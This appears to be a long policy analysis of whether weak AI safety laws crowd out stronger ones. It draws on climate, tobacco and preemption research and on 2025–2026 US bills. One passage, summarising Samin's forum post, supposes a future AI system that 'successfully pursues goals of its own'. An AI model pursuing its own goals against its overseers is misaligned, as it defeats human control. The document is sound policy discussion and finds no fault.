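Some participants in the 2023 debate expected a government pause on AI to set a precedent, so that a more ambitious pause would no longer seem outlandish. The history of recombinant DNA supports this view. The 1974 moratorium was a precaution against hazards that scientists feared, and when it ended, the field accepted strict guidelines. Authorities later relaxed some of them, but the rules are still stricter than before the moratorium, according to AI Impacts. However, that pause was short and cost far less than halting AI would. A long, expensive pause that ended without any visible benefit would be a closer test, but AI has not had one.

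Amodei says the 2023 letter came too early, yet it didn't stop him from calling for a slowdown three years later. But the labs never paused, so nobody had borne the burdens of a pause that seemed pointless, and the public may lose patience only when people do.

Manheim accepted that acting too soon has serious drawbacks, but he thought governments would be too late if they waited for agreement about the risks before preparing. Registering models and training inspectors costs much less than stopping development, and creates no overhang. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for similar preparation in 2026.

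## Do weak rules reduce support for stronger ones?

It is easier to get a legislature to register AI models and train inspectors than to impose a pause. The worry is that a weak law could reduce support for a stronger one or make it less likely to pass, which is called crowding out. Climate policy researchers have also developed the opposite idea, policy sequencing, in which weak early measures make stronger later ones easier to pass.

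### How a weak law could get in the way

A national law can bar states from passing stronger rules. Even a law that leaves legislators free to go further may make them less willing to do so. Voters may hear that Congress has passed an AI safety law and assume that the problem is solved. A committee that has spent a year on an AI bill may not want to return to the subject for several years. And when someone proposes a tougher rule, companies can point out that they comply with the existing one and ask for time to see how it works.

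A weak law can also undermine safety work inside AI companies. If it rewards paperwork, safety staff may spend time writing documents for the regulator instead of looking for dangerous behaviour in models. This can raise the risk even if no stronger law was ever going to pass.

A serious accident can quickly undo complacency. The Kill Switch bill, for example, followed news of the Hugging Face breach within days. But an accident doesn't give a legislature more time to work on laws, and it may happen too late to help.

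### Laws with a different aim

Mikhail Samin applied this worry to AI in a 2023 forum post, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*. He criticised advocates who don't mention extinction and instead propose rules against more ordinary harms, hoping to slow AI down a little or get to know policymakers.

Suppose campaigners persuade a government to restrict models that users can trick into ignoring their safeguards, or that could help someone make a biological weapon. The companies slow down at first, but they can make a lot of money by solving these problems, so they solve them. In Samin's example, OpenAI spends $2 billion on making its safeguards harder to bypass, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Both then obey the law and keep building more capable systems, until one of those systems successfully pursues goals of its own.

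Advocates who want a stronger law before that happens have to return to the same politicians with a new reason. Some of them may have accepted a delay because they expected economic benefits once companies fixed the safeguards. They would also discover that the advocates had been worried about extinction all along. By then, many officials would be used to a law with a different purpose. Samin thought it would be easier to explain the real danger at the start and get a law designed for it.

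A law aimed at lesser harms backfires only if it makes a better law less likely. Samin gave a plausible account of how this could happen but no examples of laws that had done it. He described his models as "handwavy" and later added two notes saying his views had changed. After talking to people who work in policy, he thought it might be fine to use lesser risks to get a meeting and then bring up extinction as well.

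Several readers disagreed with the original post. One argued that advocates can campaign for modest rules while also talking about extinction, and will gain contacts and experience that help them later. Another thought that early rules could serve as experiments for later ones. A third wanted even imperfect rules because they would establish that AI is an unsafe industry that needs oversight.

The third reader also put invented numbers on the choice. If there is an 80% chance that AI becomes dangerous gradually, a strategy that works half the time in that case, but never if the danger comes suddenly, has a 40% chance of success overall. That is far better than a strategy with a 5% chance in either case, which would be the better choice only if the chance of gradual danger were below 10%. But this comparison assumes that people have to pick one strategy, and it leaves out Samin's fear that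 the first would lower the odds of the second.

Concealment is less of a problem in 2026 than when Samin wrote. The FRONTIER Act and Sanders and Casar's bill both openly address catastrophe, so a legislator who has voted for either will not be surprised to hear why advocates want stronger rules.

### A carbon tax and an easier alternative

The most detailed evidence of crowding out comes from climate policy. In 2019, three behavioural scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments that paired a strong measure, a carbon tax of $40 a ton, with a weak one. The weak measure was a nudge, a policy that steers choices without forbidding or taxing anything. Electricity suppliers would enrol their customers, who could opt out, in a renewable energy plan.

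In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online read about both policies and imagined that they were policymakers. Half could introduce the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them chose the tax. The rest could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge. They could have chosen both, so it seems that some people would accept a tax if it was the only policy available but were content with just the nudge when they had that option.

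The other experiments varied the conditions:

| Participants and conditions | Support for the tax alone or offered first | Support with the nudge available or offered first | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Repeat with new participants | 72% | 63% | No |
| Same, with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% | No |
| Green energy nudge, costs emphasised | 45% | 26% | Yes |
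| Retirement savings nudge, costs emphasised | 44% | 44% | No |
| Nudge offered before the tax | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Same, with graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Last experiment | 70% | 60% | No |

Three of the drops in the table were not statistically significant on their own, although two came close (p = 0.069 and p = 0.064). When the researchers pooled their climate experiments, they found a modest effect that was very unlikely to be due to chance.

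The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, but in another experiment it cut support for expanding social security from 59% to 41%. This suggests that people were not simply reluctant to pass two policies at once, and that a weak measure reduces support for a strong one only if people think both address the same problem. Samin's argument therefore depends partly on how voters see biological weapons and loss of control. A law about the first could greatly reduce support for a law about the second if voters see both as "AI safety", but should have little effect if they see them as separate problems.

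Policy experience did little to weaken the effect. Of 4,455 graduates of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school who were invited to take part, 641 did, and more than half of them had held jobs that influenced policy. Offering them the nudge first reduced their support for the carbon tax by 17 percentage points. It also reduced their support for expanding social security from 64% to 54%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant for the group as a whole.

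The effect went in only one direction. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at around 86% in one of the experiments. This suggests that advocates who want both a strong law and a weak one can ask for the strong one first without reducing support for the weak one.

Most participants thought the nudge would cut emissions at least as much as the tax, although the tax would do far more. In the last experiment, 72% of people who were told how little the nudge would achieve supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who got no such information. Telling people that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes raised support for the tax to 73%. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

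All the choices were hypothetical. Most participants spent about five minutes on a survey for 50 cents, and none of them had to bargain with opponents or face voters. They also compared two proposals on the same day, whereas the fear about AI is that a law already in force will make people complacent for years. A drop in support also doesn't always change the outcome. In a referendum, a tax whose support fell from 76% to 59% would still pass, but one that fell from 61% to 43% would not.

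### Later experiments disagree

*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, reports two experiments with 1,800 people on climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some participants read about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, and others read about systemic ones, such as taxes. The first group was more likely to propose further policies aimed at individuals and to hold individuals responsible for the problem. It was also more likely to donate to an organisation that educates people than to one that seeks systemic reform. The researchers attribute these results to the two kinds of policy competing for limited attention, among policymakers as well as the public.

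Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested that claim in Iran and Australia and found no crowding out. In their first experiment, 303 Iranian and 308 Australian students rated ten climate measures, and the researchers varied the mix of lifestyle changes and government policies. The second experiment, with about 620 members of the Australian public, was designed to make any crowding out more likely to show up. One group rated only individual measures, another only government ones, and a third took a science quiz instead. Participants supported government policy about equally afterwards, whatever they had seen.

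Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that people in the 2023 experiments may have echoed the examples they had just read, because they had to come up with policies of their own. Australians and Iranians may also be less inclined than Americans to see the two kinds of measure as rivals. The results may also differ because participants in Iran and Australia only rated policies. People can rate a tax favorably without giving anything up, whereas choosing whether to enact it when an easier option is available is closer to what legislators do. The Iranian and Australian studies did not repeat the 2019 study's design, so their results count more against the 2023 study than against the 2019 one.

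Earlier studies also had mixed results. In one that Ghasemi and colleagues describe, Japanese participants who filled in a checklist of their energy-saving habits became less willing to raise carbon taxes. In another, recalling past green actions lowered support for a carbon tax, but the effect reversed when people thought about how those actions fitted their values.

Raimi (2022) draws on this research to advise campaigners who promote greener behaviour. It recommends that they push for specific actions with a large impact, state accurately how much those actions achieve, choose ones that resemble the policies they ultimately want, and present them as steps towards a higher goal. The advice about resemblance seems to conflict with the 2019 result, in which only the related nudge did harm. Perhaps a related measure increases support for a stronger policy when people see it as a step towards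 that policy, and reduces support when they see it as a substitute. If so, the way sponsors describe a weak AI law could affect support for stronger rules as much as the law's text does.

Applying these results to AI takes some guesswork. A carbon tax makes heating and driving more expensive for nearly everyone, while most of the direct cost of an AI safety law would fall on a few companies. Voters therefore have less reason to prefer a painless alternative. Politicians have more reason to prefer one, because those companies will fight a strict law harder than a mild one.

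### When companies act first

Voluntary action by companies can also weaken demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Their experiments covered six issues, including a possible ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups, even the activists, less inclined to seek much stricter regulation.

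The effect depended heavily on how many companies joined. In their 2017 working paper, the three reported it only when nearly all the companies in an industry took part. The published version makes the slightly more cautious claim that the effect was strongest when all of them did. A promise by one careful AI company should therefore do little to weaken support for a law, but a promise by the whole industry could weaken it more. The heads of the main American AI companies all signed the voluntary accord of September 2026.

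Companies may make such promises for this reason. In the model in Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a firm restrains itself to avoid public regulation, while activists keep up a boycott to make regulation more likely. A campaign for a strict law could therefore win voluntary measures that could then make the law harder to pass.

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler studied practices that some companies adopt voluntarily and legislators might make compulsory, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. News that companies had changed their practices might lead people to think the companies were already dealing with the issue, or it might persuade them that the issue needed regulating. In the two studies, this news could increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics.

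The two sets of results may be compatible, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what some companies were already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that would go much further. A company that gives up caged eggs shows that farmers can manage without cages, which is a good argument for banning cages but not for banning eggs. If AI works the same way, companies that publish their safety plans make it easier to require such plans by law, as California's SB 53 does, and perhaps harder to require a licence.

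### Weak laws as first steps

Most of the evidence for sequencing also comes from climate policy. Many economists have long considered a carbon price the cheapest way to cut emissions, but governments mostly began with subsidies and support for clean technology. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, an article in Nature Energy, argues that this order helped California and the European Union overcome political resistance because the early policies built up economic interest groups. A solar subsidy, for example, creates companies and jobs that depend on it. Those companies can then lobby for a carbon price, which would hurt their competitors.

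*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) generalised the idea using the cases of Germany and California. In its framework, a government identifies the barriers to a stricter policy and chooses early measures that will remove them. A weak law chosen only because it can pass isn't sequencing in this sense, since it may leave every barrier in place.

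*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policies leading towards carbon pricing. This makes it unlikely that weak climate laws usually block strong ones. It doesn't prove that they help, because governments that were always going to adopt a carbon price might have started with the easier policies. Montfort et al. (2023) reported that systematic quantitative evidence of how sequencing affects public support was still lacking.

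Early measures can also create new problems. Subsidies get more expensive as they succeed, and Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) warns that their cost and unequal effects may have political consequences.

Starting with a mild policy doesn't remove the need for a strict one later. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated the American energy system up to 2050 with subsidies alone, a carbon price alone, and subsidies followed by a carbon price after 10 or 20 years. Subsidies quickly spread clean technology but did not dramatically cut emissions in the long run. To reach the same long-term result, the later carbon price had to be about as high as it would have been without subsidies, or higher, according to Scimex's *‘Carrots’ can’t save the climate*. The simulation covers only technology and costs, so it doesn't show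 whether early subsidies would make voters or legislators more willing to accept that price.

The researchers also modelled incentives that stop and restart as governments change. In that scenario, companies delay investment and later emissions cuts cost more, as Clark reports in *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy*.

AI has no obvious counterpart to the solar industry. A disclosure law doesn't create companies that would profit from a stricter law, and subsidies for AI would mainly strengthen the companies that a strict law would restrain. Compulsory audits come closest, because they would create a profession of auditors who would benefit from more auditing, though that profession would be tiny next to the AI companies for a long time.

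Weak AI laws could still remove other barriers to strict ones. Many legislators don't know how serious the danger is, and compulsory incident reports would give them evidence. Governments also lack people who can judge whether a model is safe, and a modest law can fund training. Neither measure would reduce the companies' opposition, but both would make a strict law easier to justify and enforce.

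Time is a bigger problem. The carbon price in Luo and colleagues' scenarios arrives one or two decades after the subsidies. Amodei talks of gaining an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities. If he is roughly right about how little time there is, an AI law that takes ten years to make a stronger one possible will do so too late.

### How long a law lasts

Laws tend to stay in force once they pass. *How long do policy changes matter?*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, summarises his study of more than 800 US state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. He included only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, where luck probably decided many of the results. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

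He also tried to find out why. He saw no evidence that people change their minds in response to a policy, or that policies build their own support over time. His data best fit the explanation that people stop thinking about the issue once the vote is over. This weakens advocates' hope that a weak law will win the public over, and supports the fear that a legislature which has dealt with AI once will move on to something else. He saw slight signs that some policies lead to further steps or to a backlash, but he looked only at later versions of the same policy. His data can't show whether a disclosure law for AI would lead to a licensing law.

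The findings also count against defeating a weak law in order to wait for a better one. In Freitas-Groff's case studies of Congress, policies that failed often passed later in a weaker form. An advocate who helps defeat a modest AI bill may therefore get an even weaker one a few years later.

He found that policies persisted less when they attracted more interest after the vote. AI could well be such a case, since new models and accidents keep it in the news. Congress would then be more likely to revisit a weak AI law, to strengthen or repeal it.

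### When a weak AI law would block a stronger one

Suppose a weak law would cut the risk of catastrophe by *w* percentage points and a strong one by *s*, and that the strong law would replace the weak one. The strong law has a chance *q* of passing in time if there is no weak law, and a chance *q′* if there is. Without the weak law, the expected cut is *qs*. With it, the expected cut is *q′s* + (1 − *q′*)*w*. The weak law backfires if

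*q′* < (*qs* − *w*)/(*s* − *w*).

Take a strong law that would cut the risk by 8 points and has a 30% chance of passing without the weak law:

| Effect of the weak law on the risk | The weak law backfires if the strong law's chance ends up |
|---|---|
| Cuts it by 3 points | Never |
| Cuts it by 2 points | Below 7% |
| Cuts it by 1 point | Below 20% |
| Cuts it by half a point | Below 25% |
| None | Below 30% |
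| Raises it by half a point, through box-ticking | Below 34% |

In this example, a weak law that cuts the risk by 2.4 points or more can't backfire in this way, even if it rules out the strong law. Advocates should therefore accept nearly any weak law that does some good if they think a strong law has almost no chance, but they have more reason to hold out if they think one is close to passing.

If a law's chance of passing fell in proportion to public support, a drop like the one from 70% to 55% in the 2019 experiments would cut the strong law's chance from 30% to about 23%. A weak law worth one point would still be worth having, but one worth half a point would not. After a drop like the one from 45% to 26%, the strong law's chance would be 17%, and even the one-point law would do more harm than good. These figures are only illustrative, because legislation follows public opinion much less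 closely than this.

A weak AI law is most likely to block a stronger one if the public believes it controls the danger, every company can easily comply, and nothing in it will bring the subject back to Congress. It is more likely to lead to a stronger one if it forces companies to reveal what goes wrong, it pays for expertise that a strict regulator would need, and its sponsors admit how much it leaves undone. Requiring Congress to review the law by a set date would also help, since the main threat to further action may be that people stop paying attention.

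The FRONTIER Act does fairly well by these standards, because its incident reports and independent audits would produce both evidence and auditors. The Kill Switch bill would also require companies to report serious incidents, but its name could easily lead voters to conclude that the government can now switch off any dangerous AI. In fact, the bill might not even cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face. The 2019 researchers corrected a similar overestimate by telling people how little the nudge would do. The bill's sponsors could also explain its limits, and the experiment suggests that they wouldn't lose support by doing so.

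So far, weak AI laws have not visibly stopped politicians from proposing stronger ones. Within about a year of California passing SB 53, members of Congress had introduced or announced bills to let the government suspend dangerous models, shut systems down in an emergency and ban superintelligence. This is limited evidence, because Congress is a different legislature from California's, the Hugging Face breach happened in between, and proposing a bill is much easier than passing one.

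## When a weak national law overrides stronger state laws

A weak law can block a stronger one even if public support for the stronger one never falls. In the United States, federal law prevails over state law, and Congress can forbid the states to regulate a subject at all. States can do the same to their cities. Lawyers call this preemption. A law that sets a ceiling bars stronger state or local rules, while one that sets a floor bars only weaker ones.

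Suppose State A makes frontier developers hire outside auditors every six months, State B makes them do so every two years, and State C has no rule. Congress then requires one audit a year:

| | State rule | Under a federal ceiling | Under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Every six months | Every year | Every six months |
| State B | Every two years | Every year | Every year |
| State C | None | Every year | Every year |

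If each state's law affected only its own residents, both versions would help people in B and C, and the ceiling would hurt only people in A. But a frontier developer usually sells the same model everywhere. A company that wants customers in State A already has to audit its model twice a year, which also benefits people in the other states. The ceiling would cut its audits from two a year to one for the whole country, while the floor would change nothing.

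States can also change their rules more easily under a floor than under a ceiling. If auditors find that models now change too much in six months, a floor lets State A switch to monthly audits, while a ceiling requires it to persuade Congress first.

### What happened with tobacco

Tobacco control offers the best-documented precedent. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and calls to restrict cigarette marketing grew at every level of government. The next year Congress passed a law that required a health warning on cigarette packets but, in exchange, barred state and local controls on cigarette advertising, according to *Compromise or Capitulation*. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* describes how the industry got the warning weakened from a proposal that mentioned cancer, heart disease and death to a caution that smoking "may be hazardous".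 Tobacco companies later used the warnings to defend themselves in court against people they had made ill. Congress did not loosen the bar on state controls until 2009, when it let states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising.

Many states then blocked stronger local laws, as Congress had blocked stronger state laws. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) examined the 18 states that barred some or all local limits on indoor smoking at the end of 2001. In many states, preemption came with a weak statewide law full of exemptions. The strongest smoking rules had usually started in towns. Tobacco companies found it hard to influence policy there, so they lobbied for preemption in state capitals, where they had more influence. They and their allies often introduced a preemption bill soon after the first town in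 a state adopted or considered a smoking ordinance.

States with preemption had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances, compared with 81 in other states, but the numbers varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Indoor workers in preempting states were also less likely to have a smoke-free workplace, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The clearest result was that smokers in preempting states were less likely to support smoke-free rules, even after Mowery and colleagues adjusted for cigarette taxes, spending on tobacco control and the strength of state law. They suggest that local debates and living under a ban persuade smokers to support these rules, in which case preemption also weakens future demand for the rules it forbids.

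Cause and effect could run the other way, because companies may have found preemption easier to win in states where smokers already disliked bans. An Oregon study that Mowery and colleagues describe offers better evidence about causation. Oregon prohibited new local smoking rules but let existing ones stand. Nonsmoking bar and restaurant workers in towns affected by the prohibition had higher levels of a tobacco carcinogen in their bodies than those in towns that had kept their stronger rules.

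These bars were hard to remove. The ones in force in 2001 had lasted a median of ten and a half years. In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal one, and 12 states still had them at the end of 2011.

But preemption can also spread a strict rule. In 1990 Congress banned smoking on nearly all domestic flights, which replaced a variety of state restrictions, as *Legal Preemption and the Prevention of Chronic Conditions* notes. Strict state laws can also give an industry a reason to accept some national regulation, and it will want preemption in return. By January 1986, 26 states had passed laws requiring warnings on chewing tobacco and snuff. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning* reports that this led the manufacturers to negotiate a federal label that would override the state ones.

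### From a ten-year freeze to a three-year one

The first big attempt to preempt state AI laws offered almost nothing in return. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into a tax and spending bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, later called it a "messaging amendment" and said he had been "flabbergasted" when the House passed it, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) reports that Ted Lieu, who later co-wrote the Kill Switch bill, was willing to accept preemption if Congress first set a reasonable standard, but said state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing".

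President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, argued that an executive order can't block states. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, but it made state AI laws more expensive to pass and keep.

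In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have let states keep regulating how people use AI but barred them for three years from regulating how companies build it. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The ban on state rules and the developers' duties would have expired together unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

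Safety advocates disliked the exchange. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much state law. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn the floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to drop the freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

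A three-year freeze is short compared with the bars on stronger tobacco laws, but if Amodei is right about how little time is left, it could last for all of that time.

### What Section 9(b) would take, and what it would give

Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into smaller bills. They introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Its preemption clause, Section 9(b), is narrower than the June freeze, but Section 9 does not make it expire.

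The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. States could still pass laws that apply to businesses in general, regulate the people and companies that use AI, protect minors, and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause targets.

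In exchange, developers would take on federal duties that grow with their size:

| Developer | Main federal duties |
|---|---|
| Any that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
| Large: also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
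| Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI in three years | Let a federally licensed verifier continually assess whether the precautions are good enough |

The Secretary of Commerce's emergency suspensions could last 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and people who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

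This is stricter than SB 53, which doesn't require outside audits or let any official suspend a model. So the FRONTIER Act isn't weak in the way the 1965 cigarette law was. Its ceiling would be above most of what states now require, and states would mainly lose the ability to go further later.

The federal law would leave some gaps that a state might well want to fill. The clause would protect every company that builds an AI model, but the federal duties would start at 10²⁶ operations. A state therefore couldn't require a smaller developer to disclose catastrophic risks, even though federal law would impose no duties on that developer. As methods improve, training a dangerous model will take less computing, but the federal regulator could not lower the threshold by regulation, only raise it.

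The verifier's standard may also be too lenient. The verifier would accept precautions if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a risk many people would find intolerable. A state that objected could not order its own stricter assessment.

Section 9(b) seems to leave room for some other strict rules. It probably wouldn't bar a state from requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, because that isn't a matter of disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. A court could still decide that such a rule conflicted with the federal system. The word "new" also makes it unclear whether the clause covers existing state laws. The sponsors plainly mean to displace them, but a state could argue that an obligation from 2025 isn't new.

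### One rulebook or fifty

Technology companies argue for preemption mainly on grounds of cost. States considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The group's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

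The group's president, Matt Schruers, was more specific at a panel in Washington on 1 December. He said that some laws require online services to check their users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do it, and that states may define AI products differently. Keith reports that Schruers also expects smaller businesses to suffer most and some services to leave states where compliance is too difficult.

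These are reasonable complaints about state technology law as a whole, but they apply much less to laws about catastrophic risk, because only a few very rich companies train frontier models and New York deliberately modelled its law on California's. The companies have a better argument about fairness. If a model is the same everywhere, California's legislature effectively sets safety policy for people in Ohio who can't vote for it. Obernolte regards this as interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate, and thinks the federal government should set the limits within which states can experiment.

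States reply that they acted because Congress didn't. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose results Congress can use. His frontier AI bill, HB 286, failed after the White House opposed it. But he also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Courts could then settle any direct contradictions between state and federal law in the usual way.

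A national law has advantages for safety that neither side emphasised. The Commerce Department can employ people with access to classified evidence, and only the federal government can negotiate with China. A national law would have these advantages whether it overrode stronger state laws or set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

### The ceiling becomes a floor

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

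She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and much depends on its wording. One state might require incident reports within a day but no audits, while another requires frequent audits but allows a month for reports. Someone has to judge whether each state law as a whole is more protective than the federal one, or compare them rule by rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would do this. Companies would probably ask the courts to decide.

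A floor also gives companies less reason to support the bill. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on the combined package in December. By early December Congress had not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Trahan would then have to reintroduce it.

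Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, so a bill setting a federal floor would need at least four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. It would also need the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws. None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

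Advocates may therefore have to choose between a floor that is unlikely to pass and a ceiling with better odds. Suppose today's state laws cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and a federal law would cut it by 2. If states stay free to act, there is a 25% chance that one of them passes a law that cuts it by 4. The expected cuts are:

| | Calculation | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 | 1.75 points |
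| Federal ceiling | 2 | 2 points |
| Federal floor | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 | 2.5 points |

With these invented numbers, the ceiling is slightly better than no federal law, but it would be worse if the chance of the strong state law were above one in three. The floor adds three times as much as the ceiling, so advocates should hold out for the floor unless the ceiling is more than three times as likely to pass. They should be more willing to accept a ceiling if they doubt that any state would ever pass a much stronger law, and the states' record so far gives some reason for doubt.

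### Did weak state laws replace stronger ones?

California, New York and Colorado have each ended up with a weaker AI law than one their legislature had passed:

| State | Stronger version | Weaker version | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Yearly outside audits; the ability to shut a model down; a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
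| New York | RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | RAISE Act as the governor and legislature rewrote it | A similar ban on releasing dangerous models; fines of up to $30 million, now $3 million |
| Colorado | AI Act of 2024 | Replacement signed in May 2026 | A duty of care against discrimination; most of the required assessments |

These losses count as crowding out only if enough people would have accepted a stronger law had the weak one not existed. They may instead result from ordinary compromise, which is common in politics and produces the strongest law that enough people will accept.

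California's stronger bill, SB 1047, had a real chance of becoming law, since it passed both houses and needed only Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. Newsom vetoed it a year before he signed the weaker SB 53, so SB 53 can't have stopped it. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house, but it has not overridden any governor since about 1980. To get Newsom to accept SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had to drop a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. In Freitas-Groff's case studies of Congress, failed bills were also often followed by weaker ones.

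Newsom gave a version of the crowding-out argument as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. That concern did not stop him from signing SB 53, a weaker law that also covers only models trained with huge amounts of computing.

SB 53 could still make future laws less likely. It bars Californian cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, even stricter ones, though few cities would have tried. But it also requires a state agency to recommend updates each year, which should keep legislators from forgetting about it.

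Colorado's stronger version became law but never took effect. The 2024 act would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it with doubts, and legislators later postponed it to the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

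The case suggests that the threat of preemption can weaken a state law even when Congress has passed nothing. But Colorado was already backing away from the act before Trump's order and might have weakened it anyway. The act dealt with discrimination, so losing it probably made little difference to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

New York is the closest example of crowding out. Both houses passed the RAISE Act by well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but New York's legislators rarely override a governor and usually negotiate changes instead. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing most of the bill with language from SB 53, California's law. In December 2025, little more than a week after Trump's executive order, she signed the bill on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of California's law. She presented the result as a common standard for the two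 states.

California's weak law, SB 53, gave Hochul and the companies a ready-made alternative, which let her weaken New York's bill while still appearing to act on safety. Without it, she would have had to sign the stricter bill, veto it despite its popularity, or devise her own compromise, and nobody can be sure which she would have chosen. The companies had lobbied against the bill before SB 53 passed, and a veto would have left New York without even the weaker law. The final law also kept some things that California lacks. Developers have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53, and a new state office will oversee them.

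The two weak laws didn't stop Illinois from passing its own frontier safety bill in 2026, shortly before the June draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's office presented that draft as a way to raise the leading state laws to national standards, and the FRONTIER Act would add the outside audits that Wiener had to give up. So SB 53 may have weakened New York's law while giving Congress something to build on. Whether the second effect outweighs the first depends on whether Congress passes the bill and whether the bill sets a minimum that states can exceed.

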